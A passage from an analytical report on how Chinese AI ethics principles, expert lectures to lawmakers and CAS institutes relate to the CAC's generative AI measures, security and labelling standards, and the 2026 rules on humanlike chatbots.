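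| Personal data | A way to withdraw data and leave services | A way to withdraw permission to use data | Informed consent and no illegal collection |
| Human control | Controllable systems | Controllable systems, and the capacity to assess and control their safety | A right to leave or halt a system at any time |

The 2021 norms omit the clause on more advanced AI. If Zeng got it included in 2019, he or the committee either gave it up in 2021 or thought the general duty was enough.

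### The right to halt a system

The language on human control, by contrast, became much more definite. In the fifth principle of 2019, controllability is a quality of the technology, like reliability, that engineers should keep improving. The committee set no minimum level of controllability that a system had to meet before use.

In 2021 the committee wrote about people's rights instead. Under the third article of the norms, humans must keep full power to make their own decisions. They have the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, and to leave an interaction with AI or halt an AI system at any time, so that AI always remains under human control.

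The right to leave is fairly easy to apply, and the committee required suppliers to offer users a simple way out. The right to halt is harder because the article gives it to "humans" in general. A passenger on a self-driving bus can reasonably ask to get off, but it would be dangerous if any passenger could switch off the software that runs all the buses in a city. The article on emergencies comes closest to settling who may halt a system. It requires suppliers to be ready to help the relevant parties intervene in accordance with the law, which suggests the committee had operators and regulators in mind, though it never said so explicitly. The committee also set no technical test for whether someone could stop a given system.

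No one has published evidence of who proposed the right to halt. It fits Zeng's interest in long-term risk, but it would also appeal to officials who care about keeping order and to engineers used to fitting machines with an emergency stop.

### Groundwork or empty words

On one view, the principles and norms prepared the way for binding rules. The committee's members hoped they would. Li told China Daily that AI experts should work with legislators and entrepreneurs to write timely rules, and the experts Zhang quoted expected the 2019 principles to guide lawmakers as well as scientists. The committee also moved closer to such rules, from eight general statements in 2019 to 18 requirements for particular groups in 2021. A regulator could copy some of these requirements almost directly, such as the duty to tell users that a product contains AI.

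The more sceptical view is that such documents require nothing of a government. It can present itself abroad as responsible, and companies can endorse the text without changing a product. The absence of penalties supports this view, as does the wording of the 2019 principles, which said systems were to become auditable "gradually". The international audience clearly mattered. MOST had asked the committee to look for areas of international cooperation, and Zeng told China Daily that some 40 countries and international organisations had already published guidelines and that it was crucial for China to join the conversation.

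The dates count against a strong version of the first view. China's legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August 2021, a month before the norms came out. Under that law, companies that use automated decisions to target people with marketing must give them an option that is not based on their personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. A week later the CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms that required companies to let users switch the recommendations off. The legislature and the regulator had therefore addressed opting out, probably the most practical idea in the norms, before the committee did, and the committee may have been following them.

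The norms cover much more than recommendation and marketing, and a university or company can still base an ethics policy on them. But MOST's committee had no authority over the CAC, which was free to adopt or ignore what the experts had written. The norms are better evidence of what well-placed advisers could agree on in 2021 than of what the government was prepared to enforce.

### Zeng's other seats and ethics review

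Zeng has held many advisory posts at the same time. On the website of BrainCog, his brain-inspired AI project, he lists a seat since 2020 on the AI committee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, with no end date. Since 2021 he has also chaired the group for information technology and AI on CAS's own ethics committee. Internationally, he has advised UNESCO and the World Health Organization on AI ethics and has been a member of the UN's advisory body on AI. He is also dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) names him and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge as the programme's two leaders.

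Because Zeng sits on so many bodies, he can carry ideas between UN meetings and Chinese ministries. Agreement among these bodies is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If MOST's committee, the national ethics body and CAS's ethics committee all recommended the same thing about AI, they might all have been following the same member's advice. Zeng holds his posts personally, and none of them entitles the Institute of Automation, or CAS as a whole, to a seat when he leaves.

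The national ethics body matters because ethics review is the part of AI ethics that the government has done most to turn into procedure. In the 2021 norms, the committee asked developers to review their own work and to strengthen ethics review when they collect data and design algorithms, but it didn't say who should carry out the review or what should happen to a project that failed. The trial measures of September 2023, which CAS co-signed, require institutions doing sensitive research to have an ethics committee, which must approve the work. The industry ministry published a draft of separate review rules for AI in August 2025, and trial rules followed in 2026.

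These rules did not necessarily come from the norms. Hospitals and medical researchers had used ethics review for decades before either appeared, and the 2023 measures cover the life sciences and medicine as well as AI. Requirements such as fairness, privacy and human control are also weak evidence of where the rules came from. Zeng counted some 40 sets of AI guidelines worldwide by June 2019, and an official drafting review rules could have found the same words in most of them.

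## Advice to lawmakers and the rules on generative AI

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passes most laws between the full body's yearly sessions. It also invites specialists to lecture on subjects that may need legislation. At least two CAS scientists have given it lectures on AI, Tan Tieniu in 2018 and Sun Ninghui in 2024. The legislature published Sun's text four days after he spoke, whereas the Academic Divisions' reports take years to appear.

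### Tan Tieniu in 2018

Tan, an academician who works on computer vision, was then deputy secretary-general of CAS. He spent much of the lecture lowering expectations of AI. According to Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, machines could beat people at Go and match a professional stenographer at transcribing speech, with an error rate of 5.1%. But he said that each system did one narrow job, that research on general intelligence had barely started, and that AI had "IQ, but not EQ". He listed two misconceptions about AI, that it was about to overtake people completely and that robots would rule within 30 years.

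He also warned the lawmakers about a bubble. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, he said, local governments, companies and investors had rushed into AI with unrealistic plans. (Academicians made a similar complaint about local computing centres in 2024.)

Tan was blunt about China's weaknesses. China published the most AI papers in the world but ranked 34th for how often they were cited, adjusted for field. By a CAS measure, the United States had 1,325 high-quality papers and China had 248. More than 850,000 AI professionals worked in the United States and just over 50,000 in China. No Chinese firm was in the top ten of a ranking of AI chip companies. He told the lawmakers to learn from the US ban on sales to the telecoms company ZTE and to make sure China didn't depend on others for the core technologies of AI.

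The problems he named included loss of privacy, biased systems, traffic rules for driverless vehicles and loss of control over security. He didn't rank them or say which needed a law first. Most of his eight recommendations were about research, industry and talent. In the seventh, he argued for laws on economic grounds, saying that China's rules lagged behind its technology and that the lag could hold back further development. In the eighth, he recommended more research on AI's social effects, partly to calm the public's "panic towards AI".

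### Sun Ninghui in 2024

Sun works at CAS's Institute of Computing Technology, but Geopolitechs' *China's top lawmakers had a lecture* notes that he is an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He is therefore not a member of CAS's own Academic Divisions. He spoke on 26 April 2024, after ChatGPT had changed the discussion of AI.

The risks Sun described were much more concrete than Tan's. Most were about false content: fake videos of leaders, invented news, pornographic images of film stars, and a cloned voice that had cost a Hong Kong company 35 million dollars. He also worried that large models fabricate information, present narratives from a Western point of view and collect sensitive data. According to the translation in Backer's *Shaping Algorithmic Governance in an Era of "High Quality Development"* (2024), Sun warned that the United States could use ChatGPT to gather "Chinese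 knowledge" that China itself might not have. These concerns are close to those of the CAC, which regulates online content.

Sun asked the legislature to speed up an AI law that would provide for disclosure and audits and make clear who is responsible when a system causes harm. The rest of the lecture was mainly about competition with the United States. He said that China's chip production was two to three generations behind, and that nearly 20,000 developers worked on the software that supports Nvidia's chips, 20 times the staff of all China's AI chip companies together. He set out three choices for the country: an open or a closed technical system, better models or better infrastructure, and AI for the "virtual" economy or for industry. On the third, he contrasted an American preference for higher returns with China's greater attention to manufacturing.

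Sun had a stake in the subject on which he was advising lawmakers. He credited his own institute with developing the world's first processor architecture for deep learning in 2013, and institutes like his would benefit if the state invested more in Chinese computing. This doesn't mean he was wrong about the gap.

It is hard to find a decision that followed from either lecture. Tan asked for AI laws in 2018, and binding rules on algorithms came from 2021, but Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, traces those rules to other causes. Sun's idea of an AI law was not new either. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) reported two months before the lecture that China was already debating one. Geopolitechs described the legislature as cautious because reviving the economy and restoring business confidence came first. The Diplomat's *Chinese Leadership's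 In-House Lecture Offers Valuable Insights into China's AI Strategy* (2024) called Sun's lecture "pivotal", and Backer expected some of its suggestions to reach higher levels of government. Both wrote in June 2024, when it was too early to know whether the lecture would affect policy.

Experts from outside CAS also receive such invitations. When the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, held a study session on AI in April 2025, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the lecture. He also made policy suggestions, according to Xinhua.

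### The model law of 2023

A draft AI law already in circulation when Sun spoke came from a research project of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, not from CAS. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) calls it an unofficial scholars' draft.

The scholars went much further than Sun, proposing a National AI Office and a "negative list" of risky products and services. A developer would need a permit before starting research on anything on the list, and the office would normally have 45 days to decide on a complete application. Everything else would need only registration. Sun asked for disclosure, audits and clear responsibility but didn't propose permits for research, so his lecture is not evidence that CAS backed the model law.

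### How the CAC wrote the Interim Measures

The rules that companies had to follow came from the CAC. It published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May, according to the law firm Zhong Lun. The CAC approved the measures on 23 May, 13 days after comments closed. Six other bodies then agreed to them, including MOST, the industry ministry and the police ministry, according to the official text. All seven signed on 10 July; CAS was not among them. The CAC published the measures on 13 July, and they took effect on 15 August.

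The final text was considerably milder. Han Kun Law Offices (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比*, marked up the changes, of which these matter most:

| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Final text of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in China | Services to the public; an explicit exemption for research and development that doesn't serve it |
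| Output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve data quality |
| Bad output | Retrain within three months to stop it recurring | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no fixed deadline for retraining |
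| Security assessment | Every provider, before launch | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in some cases | No separate fine; existing laws apply, and regulators can suspend a service |

The changes on accuracy are the most important technically. A language model produces probable text, and no developer in 2023 could guarantee that all of it would be true. Nor could anyone check every statement in a training set of hundreds of billions of words. If the CAC had kept the draft's wording, every provider would have broken the rules from the first day. The final text requires providers to make an effort to achieve accuracy rather than guarantee it, and a company can show that effort by keeping records.

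The research exemption explicitly covers research institutions, so a CAS institute can build and test a model without following the measures as long as it doesn't offer the model to the public. CAS would have had good reason to ask for this exemption, but so would universities and company laboratories.

### Who asked for the changes

In *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) attribute the revision to public feedback. No CAS researcher or institute is known to have commented on the draft, advised the CAC on the measures, or officially explained them.

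That silence is weak evidence that CAS wasn't involved. The CAC receives comments by email or post and doesn't normally publish them or say which ones it accepted. It can also consult scientists at closed meetings, and other ministries can pass on an institute's views as part of their own. MOST had to agree to the final text, so CAS could have raised objections with the ministry without leaving a public record.

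The change of tone may instead have come from the Politburo. On 28 April 2023, midway through the comment period, it called for attention to the development of general AI, a good environment for innovation and the prevention of risks. The official explanation of the measures quotes this call as part of their background. The Politburo's statement gave officials a strong reason to soften the draft, whatever the scientists told them.

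Sheehan gives two examples of stronger evidence of influence, from the CAC's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or altered media). In 2020 a magazine article on how algorithms put food delivery workers in danger caused a public outcry, and within a year the CAC had included protections for these workers in its draft. Technology companies also persuaded regulators to say "deep synthesis" instead of "deepfakes". In both cases somebody outside government had published a distinctive idea or term before the CAC adopted it. Sheehan lists Zeng Yi and the Governance Expert Committee among the participants in the wider debate on AI governance, but this doesn't show that they influenced a particular rule.

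### Did the CAC use the 2021 norms?

Neither the draft nor the final version of the Interim Measures cites the 2021 norms. The CAC based the draft on the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and based the final version on those three and the law on scientific and technological progress.

The norms and the measures both deal with discrimination, privacy, transparency and reliability, but much of this was already in the three laws the CAC did cite or in its own earlier rules. The norms' most distinctive idea, a general right to halt an AI system, would be better evidence of influence, but the measures do not include it. They do require providers to stop illegal output and to let users complain, which is ordinary content regulation.

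Sun gave the legislature a list of China's existing rules in rough order of date, beginning with the 2021 norms and going on to the CAC's regulations. He didn't claim that one had led to another.

### The security standard

CAS institutes appear by name in only one part of generative AI regulation, the technical standards. The Interim Measures require some providers to assess their security but don't explain how. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a technical document, TC260-003, explaining how. The committee then developed it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which the government issued in April 2025 and which took effect that November.

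CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) gives the standard in English and lists 41 drafting organisations. The China Electronics Standardization Institute is first and the national computer emergency response centre second. CAS's Institute of Automation is 19th and its Institute of Software 24th. The list also includes Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, so companies helped write the tests for their own products.

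A drafting organisation typically sends staff to meetings, proposes wording and comments on successive drafts. The first organisation listed usually leads the work. The Chinese original also names the individual drafters, but not their employers or the clauses they worked on. Outsiders can therefore tell that the two CAS institutes took part, but not whether they wrote a whole chapter or corrected a few definitions.

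The standard asks a good deal of a company:

- **Training data.** The company samples each source before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or harmful information, it must not use the source.
- **Output.** At least 90% of sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion to discrimination and breach of copyright.
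- **Refusals.** The suggested test uses two sets of at least 500 questions each. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from the first set and no more than 5% from the second. The second set includes harmless questions on China's political system, history and beliefs, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics.
- **Users' data.** If the company trains on what users type, they must be able to switch this off easily, for example in no more than four clicks.

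The "T" in GB/T means that the standard is recommended, so companies are not legally bound to follow it. But the standard is meant to support the registration of AI services, so a company that wants approval has a strong reason to comply. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly.

The drafters treated political content more strictly than accuracy. Banned political content counts against the 90% pass rate in every service, while inaccuracy in itself is among the 31 risks only for services with high safety needs, such as medical or financial information. For other services, the drafters ask only for technical measures that bring answers closer to scientific common knowledge and mainstream opinion, so ordinary chatbots kept the softer duty of July 2023. None of the 31 risks is about an advanced system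 escaping human control, the subject closest to Zeng's clause in the 2019 principles. The reference list includes the Interim Measures but not the 2021 norms.

Computer scientists probably had the most to offer on sampling, classifiers and tests for hidden "backdoors" in a model, and CAS institutes may have had real influence in these areas. The institutes had much less say over what counted as illegal content, since the first group of risks largely follows the list in the Interim Measures.

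### Labels and humanlike chatbots

CAS is again not named in the main rules that followed. In March 2025, the CAC, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued measures on labelling AI-generated content, according to *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Providers must add both labels that people can see or hear and hidden labels in the file's data.

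A mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out the labelling details. The height of a picture's label must be at least 5% of the picture's shortest side. A video must show its label for at least two seconds. A sound file can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is "AI" in Morse code. The standard lists the Party's central cyberspace office as its only sponsor and names no drafters, so it does not show whether CAS engineers worked on it.

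In 2024, academicians warned that machine-made text was polluting human knowledge. Labels might help with that problem, but the CAC had already required them on some synthetic content in its deep synthesis rules of 2022, so the academicians could at most have encouraged it to extend an existing policy.

The CAC and four other bodies issued rules on humanlike chatbots on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, the other four were the planning commission, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to keep up an emotional relationship with the user. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) gives their aims as healthy development, national security and the protection of people's rights.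 *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the first Chinese rules to treat the pull of a humanlike machine as the main danger. That danger is a matter for psychologists at least as much as for computer scientists. CAS has an Institute of Psychology, but the institute is not known to have contributed to the rules.
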